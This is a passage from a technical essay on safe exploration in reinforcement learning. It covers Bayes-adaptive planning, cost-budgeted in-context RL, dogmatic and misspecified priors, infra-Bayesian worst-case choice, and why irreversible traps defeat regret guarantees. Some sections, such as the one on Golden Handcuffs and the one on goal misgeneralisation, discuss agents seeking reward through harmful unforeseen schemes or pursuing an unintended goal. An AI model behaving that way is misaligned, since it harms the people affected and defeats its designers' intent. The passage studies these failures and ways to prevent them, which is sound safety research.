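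BAMCP also saves computation by not applying Bayes' rule inside the search. Suppose 1,000 simulations at the bridge begin with a test, about 800 with a sound bridge and 200 with a rotten one. About 720 of the first group and 20 of the second produce a "sound" result. The bridge is rotten in 20 of the 740 simulations that reach that branch, or 2.7%, which is the correct belief after one "sound" result. The proof in *Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) relies on the planner choosing each action without using the drawn θ. If it used θ, the simulations following an action would no longer represent the belief.

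BAMCP also saves time by drawing only the parts of θ that a simulation needs, which made planning 35 times faster in a maze with 264 states and three flags to collect. With at most 1.5 seconds per step, BAMCP scored 965 in that maze, compared with 671 for SBOSS and 185 for BEB, which adds a bonus to a frozen belief. BAMCP had the highest score on all four standard tasks using the same constant c, while BEB needed a different bonus on each task to do its best. None of these tasks contained a trap, so the scores measure how well the agents found rewards, not how well they avoided disasters.

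### When the samples miss the danger

*Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2018) notes that BAMCP approaches the Bayes-optimal policy as the number of simulations goes to infinity. But a real agent acts after a finite number of simulations, and a rare disaster may not appear in any of them.

Suppose a crash loses 1,000 points and the robot has reached a lead of 2. The bridge still has a 0.3% chance of being rotten, and the exact plan is to test again. If the planner simulates crossing 1,000 times, there is a 4.6% chance that every simulation uses a sound bridge. In that case, crossing appears to be worth the full 10 points, and the robot crosses too early.

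Rarer and larger losses make the problem worse. If the bridge is rotten with probability 0.1% and a crash loses 100,000 points, crossing loses about 90 points on average. The chance of drawing no rotten bridge is 61% with 500 simulations of crossing and 0.7% with 5,000. Rarer disasters require more simulations, but if every simulation so far has gone well, the results give no reason to run more.

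Sampling can also make the robot too cautious. Suppose a crash loses 100 points and the first simulated crossing at some point in the tree uses a rotten bridge, so the average return for crossing there is −100. With c = 3, the value used in the BAMCP experiments, the exploration term for an action tried once is only about 11 after a million visits. The planner will not try crossing there again, even if two "sound" results have made it the best action. The convergence proof suggests a c larger than the maximum reward divided by 1 − γ, which would correct this mistake but spread the search over many more poor actions.

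A designer who knows which worlds are dangerous can draw them more often and reduce their weight to compensate. In the example with a 0.3% chance of rot, the planner could use a rotten bridge in half its simulations and give each of these a weight of 0.006. Almost every search would then include the danger, and the weighted average would still be correct. This only helps with dangers the designer has identified beforehand.

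### Agents that practise exploring

Meta-reinforcement learning does most of the computation before deployment, using the distribution of training tasks as the prior. The designer trains a neural network with memory to maximize its total return on each task, including the return it earns while still identifying the task. If training succeeds, the network approximates the Bayes-optimal policy without explicitly calculating a belief.

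Hoppmann and Scholz describe RL² as the first landmark among agents that adapt through memory. It uses a recurrent neural network that keeps its memory between episodes of the same task. VariBAD, a later method, trains a second network to turn the history into an approximate belief about the task, which the policy takes as input. DeepMind's Adaptive Agent applies the memory-based approach at a much larger scale, with a curriculum that automatically selects suitable training tasks.

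These agents can learn to run tests. If 20% of the training bridges are rotten and a crash loses 100 points, the best policy the network can learn is to test until one result outnumbers the other by two. All the crashes it learns from can happen in a simulator. If every training bridge is sound, a test only loses a point, so training removes any tendency to test. Even if some are rotten, the best policy for the training tasks is still to cross at once when the share is below about 1.4%. An agent trained this way will crash on one in five bridges if 20% of those it later meets are rotten.

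Rare disasters are hard to learn from even when their losses are large enough to matter. Suppose one training bridge in 10,000 is rotten and a crash on it loses a million points. Crossing without testing the bridge loses about 90 points on average. If the network learns from batches of 1,000 bridges, however, 90% of the batches contain no rotten bridge, and each of these makes the network more likely to cross. As in tree search, the designer can include more rotten bridges and give each one less weight, but only if the designer knows that rotten bridges exist.

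### Cost budgets for agents that adapt in context

Recent work adds separate safety limits to agents of this kind. In in-context reinforcement learning, the network's parameters stay fixed after training, and the agent adapts to a new task only through the history it receives as input. Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, require the expected cost of every episode on the new task to stay within a budget δ. During training, their method, SCARED, maximizes

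E[ Σₖ G(τₖ) ] − λ Σₖ max{ 0, E[G_c(τₖ)] − δ }

where G(τₖ) is the return of episode k and G_c(τₖ) its cost. The penalty applies only to episodes that exceed the budget, and λ rises when the worst episode does so. Moeini and colleagues prove that if this process settles, it settles on the best policy that meets the budget. The proof assumes that the policy is the exact maximizer for the current λ, which neural network training does not guarantee.

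In one of the tasks used to test SCARED, an agent looks for a goal in a 9 by 9 grid with 25 obstacles. It can see only its own position, and each step onto an obstacle adds 1 to the cost. The goals and obstacles were mostly near the centre during training and mostly near the edges in the tests. SCARED's return rose and its cost fell over successive episodes, here and in the other test environments. With a larger cost budget, it took more risks and got a higher return, and nearly all episodes stayed within the budget.

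This is evidence that a network can learn to explore carefully in places that differ from its training tasks. But the agent finds obstacles by running into them and remembering where they were. This works because each collision carries a penalty of 1 and the agent can continue. At the bridge, the agent would have to crash to learn in the same way.

An agent can also check its actions against the budget after training. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) predicts the total future cost of each action and multiplies that action's probability by e^(−x), where x is the amount by which the predicted cost exceeds the remaining budget. Suppose the agent is equally inclined towards two actions and has 3 units of budget left. If the predicted costs are 2 and 5, it still takes the second action 12% of the time. Kwon and colleagues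 treat the prediction as a warning, not proof, because a learned model can be wrong.

After a short period of adaptation, the shield gave a higher return than a strong baseline in four of five environments, with an equal or lower average cost in all five. Most violations occurred when the budget was close to zero, so that even a small cost exceeded it. A designer who wants to prevent catastrophes would need a budget that low.

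The effect of the training data is clearest when the agent learns by imitation. Safe Algorithm Distillation trains a network to reproduce the learning histories of another algorithm. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the network can learn only the behaviour in those histories, so they use a teacher that explores more when more budget remains. In their running tasks, where exceeding a hidden speed limit incurs a cost, the network learns from a teacher that keeps searching until it first exceeds the limit.

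They also propose A-Lag, which makes actions with a high predicted cost less likely and adjusts the strength of this penalty after each episode:

λₖ₊₁ = λₖ + η (G_c(τₖ) − B₀)/B_max

Here B₀ is the budget for the current task, B_max is the largest budget in the training range, and η sets the size of each adjustment. The method also keeps λ between zero and a fixed maximum. A-Lag had a lower average cost than Safe Algorithm Distillation in all five environments, but an average can hide frequent or large violations, so the paper also reports their frequency and size.

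| Environment | Method | Episodes over budget | Average excess in those episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Safe Algorithm Distillation | 35.6% | about 6 |
| Ant | A-Lag | 18.4% | about 12 |
| HalfCheetah | Safe Algorithm Distillation | 12.3% | about 20 |
| HalfCheetah | A-Lag | 15.8% | about 13 |

In Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, A-Lag exceeded the budget about half as often but by twice as much. In HalfCheetah, a two-legged one, it did so more often but by less. If exceeding the budget at all is catastrophic, only the frequency matters, and neither method's frequency is close to acceptable.

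A-Lag starts every new task with λ = 0 and raises it only after an episode goes over budget, so it gives no extra protection in the first episode. It also predicts only the immediate cost of an action. If driving into a crater has no immediate cost but traps the rover, A-Lag does not steer the rover away from it.

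## Dependence on the prior and on the hypotheses considered

Even an agent that solves its planning problem exactly is only as safe as the belief it starts with. A simple argument suggests that this is a serious weakness near a catastrophe:

1. A Bayes-optimal policy is best only on average under the agent's prior.
2. Before the first catastrophe, the agent has no data about it.
3. The prior therefore largely decides how the agent behaves towards the catastrophe.

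The first premise is true by definition, but a wrong prior does little harm if evidence soon corrects it. The table shows the average value that three robots would actually obtain at the bridge if each computed an exact plan from a different prior.

| Actual share of rotten bridges | Robot with a 1% prior | Robot with a 20% prior | Robot with a 50% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.90 | 7.33 | 6.72 |
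| 20% | −12.00 | 5.22 | 4.99 |
| 50% | −45.00 | 1.89 | 2.25 |

The prior matters most when it determines whether the agent gathers any evidence. The robot with a 1% prior does badly because it crosses without testing, as would any robot with a prior below about 1.4%. The robots with priors of 20% and 50% both run tests and cross at a lead of 2. They differ only in when they give up, so their results are never more than 0.61 points apart.

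The second premise fails when the prior connects something safe, such as a test, to the danger. But that connection may be wrong too. Suppose the robot believes its tests are right 90% of the time, but they are right only 60% of the time. It still crosses at a lead of 2, but it now crosses 31% of rotten bridges instead of 1.2%. It values this plan at 5.22 points, but the plan is worth about −4.5. A designer can at least check the connection in advance by running the test on bridges whose condition is known.

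The conclusion therefore holds in a weaker form. The prior determines the agent's behaviour when the agent can't gather evidence safely or doesn't think the evidence is worth gathering.

### Too bold and too cautious

If the robot's prior gives a 1% chance that the bridge is rotten, it expects to earn 8.9 points by crossing at once. A plan that starts with a test could match this only if the test were perfect, so the robot crosses without testing. If 20% of bridges are actually rotten, it loses 12 points on average, when it could have earned an average of 5.22 by testing first.

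The opposite error needs only a tiny probability if the loss is large. Suppose that no test exists and that a crash loses a million points. If the robot gives the hazard a probability p, crossing is worth

10(1 − p) − 1,000,000p

which is negative once p exceeds about 1 in 100,000. The robot then refuses. Waiting teaches it nothing, so it refuses for ever, even if the bridge is sound.

Few designers could say whether such a probability should be 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million. To be 95% confident that a collapse happens on fewer than 1 in 100,000 crossings, someone would have to observe about 300,000 crossings without a collapse. The bold robot discovers its mistake when a bridge collapses, but the cautious one never discovers its own because it doesn't cross.

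### Priors that stop an agent from learning

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that a prior can keep an agent from changing its policy. They study AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans Bayes-optimally with a prior that gives some weight to every computable environment. For any computable policy π and rewards between 0 and 1, they construct a "dogmatic" prior that makes AIXI follow π as long as the expected future reward from π exceeds a small ε.

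The construction starts from an ordinary mixture of environments, ξ, and adds one special environment, ν. As long as the agent follows π, ν behaves exactly like ξ. If the agent ever departs from π, ν gives it a reward of 0 for ever, which Leike and Hutter call hell. The new mixture is

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

If ε is 0.1, the agent gives ν a weight of 1/1.1, or 91%, and ξ a weight of 9%. Departing from π earns nothing in ν and at most 1 in ξ, so its expected reward is at most 0.09. An agent that expects more than 0.1 from π therefore keeps following it. The weight on ν stays at 91% because ν and ξ predict the same observations as long as the agent follows π.

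One of their examples is an agent that has to predict a sequence of bits. If π predicts every third bit correctly, its average reward is 1/3. The agent keeps following π even though guessing at random would earn 1/2.

Leike and Hutter regard such priors as unnatural, and a designer would be unlikely to choose one by accident. But the result shows that giving the true environment some weight isn't enough, since this prior gives weight to every computable environment. The result also applies beyond AIXI, to any Bayesian agent whose designer can freely reweight the possible environments. The notable exception is the class of ergodic MDPs, which can't contain a hell because the agent can always get back to where it was, though the exception holds only if the agent looks further and further ahead over time.

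Economists had found a milder form of the problem much earlier. In *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, Rothschild (1974) studied a seller who doesn't know how demand depends on price. According to *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010), he showed that a seller who discounts future earnings and chooses optimally from a finite set of prices may never learn the truth about demand.

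Harrison and colleagues give an example in which learning stops. A seller does not know whether the probability of a sale at price p is 1.4 − 0.9p or 0.8 − 0.3p. At a price of 1, both formulas give a probability of one half, so the seller cannot learn which is true from sales at that price. A seller who gives the second formula a probability of 2/3, and maximizes only the expected revenue from the next customer, will set this price, and the belief will never change. The seller loses about 8% of the best possible revenue if the first formula is true and about 6% if the second is.

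That seller is short-sighted, but according to Harrison and colleagues, McLennan proved in 1984 that the optimal policy can also end at such a price when the seller values future revenue, but at a discount. Loertscher and McLennan (2020), in *Some People Never Learn, Rationally*, extend the result to problems with more unknowns. They describe a ratchet in which the agent's actions become less informative as its belief approaches the point where it stops learning, so the belief moves away again only slowly. Their theorem covers agents that give future rewards a small but positive weight. Very patient agents generally avoid nearly uninformative actions.

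Patience helps the seller because a trial price loses a little revenue once, while what the seller learns improves every later sale. Patience does not help an agent that believes departing from π may lead to hell, because a longer future increases the possible gain and the possible loss from departing in the same proportion.

### The trap-bandit experiment

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) measured the harm from a wrong prior in a small simulation. An agent repeatedly chooses between two arms of a slot machine. One pays 1 point with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent does not know which is which. The world is either safe or risky, and in a risky world the better-paying arm is a trap that sometimes loses 1,000 points.

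The comparison is between two Bayesian agents and a worst-case agent. One Bayesian agent is greedy, choosing the arm with the highest expected reward on the next pull, and the other uses Thompson sampling. The worst-case agent has an ordinary prior about which arm pays better, but it doesn't assign probabilities to whether the world is safe or risky. Instead, it values each arm according to whichever of those two worlds is worse for that arm.

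| Actual share of risky worlds | Agent | Agent's prior for a risky world | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | Regret at the 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Worst-case | None | 4.0% | 9.6 | 144.0 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 4.0% | 9.6 | 144.0 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 65.0% | 609.6 | 960.0 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
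| 1% | Worst-case | None | 0.0% | 39.6 | 40.0 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

In mostly risky worlds, the greedy agent with the right prior did as well as the worst-case agent. With the wrong prior, it had a catastrophe in 65% of runs instead of 4%. In mostly safe worlds, the worst-case agent did much worse than the Bayesian agents, with a median regret of 39.6 against 0.4 for the greedy agent.

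The regret figures are consistent with runs of 100 pulls and a 1% chance of the large loss on each pull of the trapped arm. With these values, the better-paying arm earns 0.4 points more per pull than the other in a safe world and 9.6 points less in a risky one. A Bayesian agent should therefore prefer it only if the probability of a risky world is below 4%. A prior of 5% would have made the agent favour the other arm, even though it would also have been far too low where 99% of worlds are risky.

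Neither Bayesian agent planned over its future beliefs, so the experiment does not measure how a Bayes-optimal policy would perform. Full planning would probably have helped little with the 1% prior, because the agent can discover the trap only by pulling the trapped arm and so has no safe test to plan for.

In mostly safe worlds, the worst-case agent gives up about 40 points per run. An agent that always used the higher-reward arm would have at least one catastrophe in roughly 0.6% of runs and would lose about 10 points per run to catastrophes on average. Giving up 40 points to avoid that loss makes sense only if the designer distrusts the 1% figure or thinks 1,000 points understates the harm.

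### Hazards that the model leaves out

All the agents in this experiment considered both safe and risky worlds, even if some gave them the wrong probabilities. Leaving out the true world is a worse error. Realisability is the assumption that the prior gives the true environment positive probability. When this assumption fails, Bayes' rule cannot correct the omission, because it multiplies each prior probability by a factor, so a probability of zero stays zero.

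Suppose the robot's tests examine the planks of the bridge, and its model includes rotten planks as the only cause of collapse. In reality, 20% of bridges have rotten planks, and another 5% have sound planks but broken cables. The robot tests until one result leads by two, as before, and calculates a crash probability of 0.24%. The true figure is 5.2%, and the plan is worth −0.2 points instead of 5.22. Further tests would only make the robot more confident. If a broken cable made the bridge collapse, the robot would conclude that the planks had been rotten.

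*Active learning with a misspecified prior* (Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack, 2017) describes what happens to beliefs in such cases. If the agent's actions do not affect the data, the belief concentrates on the hypotheses whose predictions are closest to the truth (Berk, 1966). If they do, the belief may never settle.

In their example, a seller can set a low, middle or high price and considers two hypotheses about profit. Both are wrong.

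| Price | Profit under hypothesis 0 | Profit under hypothesis 1 | True average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | −3 | −1.3 |
| Middle | 0 | 0 | −0.3 |
| High | −3 | 1 | −1.3 |

A seller who believes hypothesis 1 sets the high price. The true profit at that price is closer to what hypothesis 0 predicts, so the seller shifts belief towards hypothesis 0 and eventually switches to the low price. The results at the low price then favour hypothesis 1. An impatient seller settles at the middle price, where the two hypotheses agree and learning stops. A patient seller values information too highly to settle there, and keeps switching between the high and low prices for ever.

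The patient seller therefore earns −1.3 on average and the impatient one −0.3. Both follow the optimal policy for their beliefs and discount rates, but the patient seller does worse because it values learning more, and data can't identify the true hypothesis when both of the hypotheses considered are false.

An agent's beliefs can also converge to a false model. Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2020) show that a long-run outcome must be an equilibrium in which the agent's action is optimal under its belief, and that belief fits the data the action produces at least as well as any other belief its prior allows. This condition allows the agent to be wrong about actions it does not take.

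Realisability is hard to satisfy outside small examples. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Vanessa Kosoy argues that an agent has to compute with all of its hypotheses, so it is more complex than any of them and cannot fit a full model of itself, or of a world that contains it, into its hypothesis space. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, give another reason, which applies when two players learn about each other. A strategy that does well against every strategy in some class may itself lie outside that class. If one player's strategy is in the class, the other's may not be, so at least one of them faces an opponent that its model leaves out.

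### Costs that the model omits or misstates

The agent can also be wrong about the reward, and even a perfect belief about the dynamics would not correct this. If the designer sets a penalty of 100 points for a crash that really does 1,000 points of harm, the robot crosses at a lead of 2 when it should wait for a lead of 3. If the designer forgets that a bystander may be standing under the bridge, the robot gives the bystander no weight.

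One remedy is to treat the reward as unknown too, by adding a second hidden parameter, ω. The state becomes (s, θ, ω) and the reward becomes R_ω(s, a). The agent then holds a joint belief about θ and ω and plans as before.

Suppose the robot considers losses of 100 and 1,000 equally likely. It cannot learn which is correct before a crash, so it plans for the average of 550 and waits for a lead of 3. This plan is worth about 4.32 points. If it could ask someone which loss is correct, it would use the best plan for that loss and expect to score (5.22 + 4.19)/2, or about 4.71. It should ask if asking deducts less than 0.39 points. An agent that treats its stated reward as certain would have no reason to ask.

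This repairs uncertainty among losses that the designer has listed, but three problems remain:

- A harm that appears under no value of ω still has no effect on the plan.
- The agent needs evidence about ω. If its reward signal shows 10 points after a crossing that injured someone, and the model treats that signal as the true reward, then observing more rewards will strengthen the error.
- Very large losses can dominate the average. A 1% chance that a crash loses a million points, and a 99% chance that it loses 100, give an average loss of about 10,100. The robot's plan then depends almost entirely on the 1%.

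*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) uses this last effect as a safeguard. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows a reward of −L. After a long run of good rewards, the agent can gain little by trying something new, and its prior tells it that it could lose a great deal.

Suppose the agent earns 0.8 per step, and a new scheme would give it either 1 per step forever or the worst possible reward forever. If the worst reward is 0, the agent accepts the scheme when the probability of the bad result is below 20%. If the worst reward is −99 (L = 99), it accepts only when that probability is below 0.2%. The agent can therefore avoid a harmful way of getting reward that the designer never thought of, without understanding the harm, because the scheme is new.

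This mechanism is close to Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior, in which fear of hell keeps the agent to a familiar policy. That protects the agent if the familiar policy is good, but is a fault otherwise. Ebtekar and Cohen's agent gets new experience by sometimes handing control to a mentor, which they assume is safe. They also assume that the true environment is in the agent's mixture, so their method still requires realisability.

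### Broader priors

The natural Bayesian way to handle a wrong prior is to use a less confident one. A designer who is unsure how many bridges are rotten can give the robot a hierarchical prior, which is a prior over possible priors. Suppose the designer is 90% sure that 1% of bridges are rotten but allows a 10% chance that 20% are. The probability that the first bridge is rotten is then 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%. This exceeds the 1.4% threshold, so the robot runs a test.

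For a single bridge, only this average matters, so a plain prior of 2.9% would lead to the same plan. The hierarchy matters when the robot meets many bridges, because each one is evidence about the others. A small doubt about the bridges is enough to make the robot test at first. After ten sound bridges in a row, the 20% share is much less plausible, the estimate falls to about 1.25%, and the robot stops testing.

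A designer can also add a catch-all hypothesis, such as "the bridge may collapse for a reason not in this model". This is useful if the designer can roughly estimate its probability, as an engineer might from records of past failures. Without records, the probability is arbitrary, and no test can lower it because nothing defines what evidence would count against the hypothesis. If a collapse would lose a million points, a catch-all probability of 1 in 100,000 again stops the robot permanently.

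Even that refusal depends on treating the near side as safe. If the unknown hazard is equally likely to harm a robot that waits, it lowers the value of both choices equally and gives no reason to prefer either. A catch-all hypothesis therefore produces caution only when the designer has decided which actions it applies to.

### Sets of priors and worst-case choice

Another reply is for the designer to give a range for the probability of rot, such as 1% to 50%, instead of a single number. The robot then chooses the plan with the best value at the least favourable probability in that range. At the bridge this is 50%, so the robot acts like the one with a 50% prior. Its average value is at least 2.25 points anywhere in the range. If the true share is 20%, it earns 4.99 instead of 5.22, and if it is 1%, it earns 6.72 instead of 8.90.

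The range now needs a justification. If it extended to 90%, even perfect information would be worth only 1 point. A single test deducts the same amount, so the robot would refuse without testing.

Infra-Bayesianism develops this idea into a general theory of learning. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (Diffractor and Kosoy, 2020) presents it as an answer to misspecified priors. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The agent can still have a prior over hypotheses and learn which fit the data. Within each hypothesis, it plans for the worst distribution in the set. This separates uncertainty to which the agent can assign probabilities from Knightian uncertainty, where it has no basis for assigning them.

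Updating a set of distributions is harder than updating one. Suppose a flood has closed one of two bridges, and the robot has no idea which. A coin toss sends it to the east or west bridge. Trying to cross earns 10 points if the bridge is open and nothing if it is closed, while turning back earns 4. Before the toss, always trying to cross is the better plan, because it averages 5 points whichever bridge is closed. But once the robot reaches either bridge, the worst case is that this bridge is closed, so trying to cross would earn nothing and turning back looks better. The robot therefore always turns back and earns 4 points.

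Infra-Bayesian updating prevents this by keeping account of what the plan would have earned if the coin had landed the other way. Each member of the set becomes a pair (λμ, b), where μ is a probability distribution, λ is a weight and b is that stored value. The agent evaluates a plan with reward f by

min over (λμ, b) of { λ E_μ[f] + b }

After the toss sends the robot east, λ is one half. If the east bridge is closed, the west one is open and b = ½ × 10 = 5, so trying to cross is worth ½ × 0 + 5 = 5 and turning back is worth 7. If the east bridge is open, b = 0, so trying to cross is worth ½ × 10 + 0 = 5 and turning back is worth 2. The worst case is 5 for trying to cross and 2 for turning back, so the robot keeps to its original plan.

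This approach can also stop an agent from learning. Aryal and colleagues describe two arms whose chances of paying 1 point may change at every step, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The worst-case agent always chooses the second arm because its chance of paying never falls below 0.4. Even if it repeatedly saw the first arm pay more, it would not switch, since an opponent could lower that arm's chance as soon as the agent chose it. Aryal and colleagues consider this the correct response when the mechanism that changes the chances is unknown. But if the mechanism is harmless, the agent gives up reward forever. A Bayesian agent with a uniform prior over the permitted chances would also start with the second arm.

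Kosoy and Pathak make the standard of success explicit. In each round, the agent chooses an arm x, and an adversary chooses the distribution of the outcome from a set h\*(x) that the agent does not know. Over T rounds, the regret is

T × maxₓ min over P in h\*(x) of E_P[r] − E[total reward]

Regret is measured against the best result the agent could have guaranteed if it had known the sets but not the adversary's choices. In the example with changing arms, that is 0.4 per step, even if the second arm actually yields 0.8. For a special case with linear rewards and constraints, there is a learning method that runs in polynomial time and has regret of order √T, ignoring logarithmic factors. Several small generalisations of this case are NP-hard. These are bandit problems, in which a choice does not affect what the agent can do later, so the results do not cover traps.

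Their guarantee also requires one of the agent's hypotheses to be true, but only as a partial description, which is a real improvement. For the bridge with the cables, the designer could specify how the tests relate to the planks and add that up to 2% of bridges with sound planks may collapse for other reasons. The description would be true whatever those reasons were, and the original plan would still be worth about 3.5 points in the worst case. But if the true share were 6%, the description would be false and the guarantee would no longer apply. If the designer allowed for 7% as a precaution, the robot would refuse every bridge.

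Shields and confidence sets also depend on assumptions that the agent cannot check by itself. A confidence set fails when the ground has an unexpected crack, much as the robot's prior fails when a cable is broken. The need for assumptions is therefore no reason to prefer these methods to planning over beliefs.

Specifying a prior means assigning a probability to every hazard, which is hardest to justify for rare ones. The worst-case robot needs only a set of hazards to consider, so errors in their relative probabilities do no harm. But when no test exists, whether that robot ever crosses depends entirely on which hazards are in the set.

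## Why traps defeat learning guarantees, and what a mentor adds

A learning guarantee covers every environment in some class without weighting them by a prior, so a designer who had one would not have to assign the right probability to every hazard. The usual guarantee is that the agent's regret is sublinear, meaning it grows more slowly than the number of steps T, so the average shortfall per step approaches zero. Traps make this guarantee impossible unless the agent has extra help.

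### Two doors

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) explains the difficulty with the "Heaven or Hell problem", in which an agent has two untried actions. One has an unbounded positive reward and the other an unbounded negative reward, and nothing distinguishes them in advance. The agent can only guess, so it cannot guarantee low regret.

If the choice is permanent, the problem arises even with small rewards. Suppose two doors lock behind anyone who enters. Behind one, the agent earns 1 point per step, and behind the other it earns nothing. If it enters the left door with probability p and the right door otherwise, its expected regret over T steps is

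(1 − p)T if the left door is the good one, and pT if the right door is

The two regrets add up to T, so the regret is at least T/2 in one of the worlds, whatever p is. With two slot machines instead of doors, the agent could try one, see that it pays nothing and switch, losing only 1 point in total. The agent starts with the same uncertainty in both cases, but the doors prevent it from using what it learns.

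Waiting does not solve the problem. If the agent earns 0.9 points per step outside the doors, staying there gives it a regret of 0.1T in both worlds. No combination of waiting and guessing can bring the regret below 0.1T in both.

A Bayes-optimal agent enters a door if its belief that the door is the good one exceeds 90%, and otherwise it waits. With a belief of 95%, it expects to earn 0.95T, which is the best it can do with what it knows. Its expected regret is still 0.05T, because regret is measured against a policy that always enters the good door, and the agent's regret is T if it enters the wrong one.

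Any useful guarantee therefore needs an assumption that gives the agent some information about the doors. Liaw and Plaut sort earlier work by the assumption it makes. The agent may know the safety constraint from the start, have a safe action to fall back on, or be able to ask a mentor, which is an outside policy assumed to act safely.

Work that relies on a fallback action often also assumes that the action stays within the safety budget by a known margin and that the harm from any single step is bounded. Suppose the budget is an average cost of 1 per step, the fallback has a cost of 0.6, and no action has a cost above 10. The agent can then take any action on 4% of its steps and use the fallback on the rest, because 0.04 × 10 + 0.96 × 0.6 is just under 1. If one step could have a cost of a million, the agent could experiment on almost none of its steps.

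### Becoming optimal in every environment

Asymptotic optimality is a weaker aim, since it ignores everything the agent loses before it learns to act well. Cohen and colleagues examine it for agents that cannot rule out any computable environment. They call an agent strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment and with probability 1,

V\*(hₜ) − V^π(hₜ) → 0 as t → ∞

where V\*(hₜ) is the best value still available, as in the definition of recoverability, and V^π(hₜ) is the value of the agent's own policy. Weak asymptotic optimality requires only that the average of this gap over time approaches zero, so the agent may keep making occasional experiments as long as they become a vanishing share of its actions.

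Very few known agents meet either standard. A Thompson sampling agent that acts on each environment it samples for increasingly long periods is weakly optimal. Inq, which explores more often when it expects to gain more information, is strongly optimal if it discounts future rewards geometrically. Simpler rules fail in such a broad class of environments. For example, an ε-greedy agent that acts at random with probability 1/t may never learn about an effect that appears only once every 2ᵗ steps.

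Cohen and colleagues prove that asymptotically optimal agents of both kinds must try everything infinitely often. The reasoning for a strongly optimal agent is roughly as follows:

1. Suppose a robot keeps getting the chance to drive over a ledge, and gives up for good after N attempts.
2. Some computable environment matches the real one exactly, except that attempt N + 1 leads to the maximum reward forever.
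3. The robot sees the same things in both environments, so it also gives up in the second one.
4. There it misses the maximum reward forever, so it is not asymptotically optimal in every environment.

The argument requires that the robot's actual prospects stay below the maximum, since otherwise it would lose nothing by giving up. Cohen and colleagues call this the No Heaven assumption. It allows the maximum reward to occur infinitely often but rules out rewards that stay near the maximum forever. They say their conclusions hold for all existing asymptotically optimal agents even without it.

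If each attempt has a 1% chance of destroying the robot, the robot has about a 50% chance of surviving 69 attempts, and its chance of survival approaches zero as the number of attempts grows.

They prove that, for a strongly optimal agent, any given event will with probability 1 either happen or become inaccessible. An event is inaccessible if, after some time, the agent never again has a recognisable opportunity to cause it with even a small fixed probability. When the event is the agent's own destruction, they call an agent that can no longer access it "incapacitated". A person or an autopilot that could no longer destroy itself by any action would have lost most of its normal abilities.

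The theorem gives no bound on how soon this happens. If the robot made its attempts at steps 2, 4, 8 and so on, the 69th would come at about step 6 × 10²⁰. The result also depends on requiring the robot to be optimal in every computable environment. A designer who is sure that there is no heaven below the ledge can give that environment no weight, and the robot then has no reason to look. But this means relying on a prior, which the guarantee was supposed to replace.

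A Bayes-optimal agent may stop exploring before it has tried everything, as the robot in the inner lane did. Ebtekar and Cohen point out that this does not make it safe, because its prior determines whether it avoids traps or enters them. Almost any policy is Bayes-optimal for some prior, so Bayes-optimality alone guarantees neither learning nor survival.

### Is safe exploration just low-regret learning?

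These results are relevant to a dispute about what safe exploration means. An agent that trains in episodes can explore in two ways. Within an episode, it can gather information to use before the episode ends, and an agent that solves a POMDP does this without an extra incentive. Across episodes, a training algorithm makes the agent try actions so that it does better in later episodes. This usually requires an extra incentive, which can lower the return in the current episode.

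In one view, research on safe exploration should aim to make the second kind of exploration less harmful. This view rejects the more common definition, that the agent should avoid accidental mistakes, because avoiding what the agent itself would count as mistakes is part of being capable.

On the same view, an agent explores to achieve the goal it has learned, not to check whether its designer intended that goal. Suppose a robot has trained in mazes where a green arrow always marked the exit. In a new maze where the arrow is somewhere else, the robot may search efficiently for the arrow without ever testing whether it was supposed to find the exit.

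In an Alignment Forum comment collected in *All of JesseClifton's Comments + Replies*, JesseClifton suggested that the first distinction might be unnecessary. The whole training process is a sequence of episodes from a POMDP, and a learning algorithm incurs some total regret over that sequence. If catastrophes are possible and would dominate that regret, a low-regret algorithm has to avoid them while still gathering information for later episodes. Safe exploration would then have the same goal as learning in general.

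This works when each episode starts afresh and the losses are large enough. Over a million episodes, an algorithm with a regret of √T loses 1,000 points. That allows ten crashes of 100 points each, but not a single crash of 10,000. JesseClifton's condition that catastrophes dominate the total is therefore essential.

If damage carries over from one episode to the next, an algorithm's regret depends on the state we measure it from. If we measure from the state the agent has already reached, regret can stay low even for an algorithm that keeps exploring at random and eventually enters every trap it repeatedly encounters. Measuring from the original state counts the full loss from entering a trap, but the two-door example shows that no algorithm can then guarantee low regret.

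JesseClifton's proposal therefore describes the goal correctly if regret is measured from the start, but traps make that goal unachievable without further assumptions. Much of the work on safe exploration is finding assumptions strong enough to make low regret possible but weak enough to be true. Low regret under the stated reward also does not show that the reward is the intended one, so the concern about the wrong goal remains.

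### When the agent can do nothing

Liaw and Plaut study what an agent can learn if it has no mentor but can always abstain. At each step, the agent sees an input x and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits to a policy learned beforehand. The reward r(x, 1) for committing is at most 1 but has no lower limit. The inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution.

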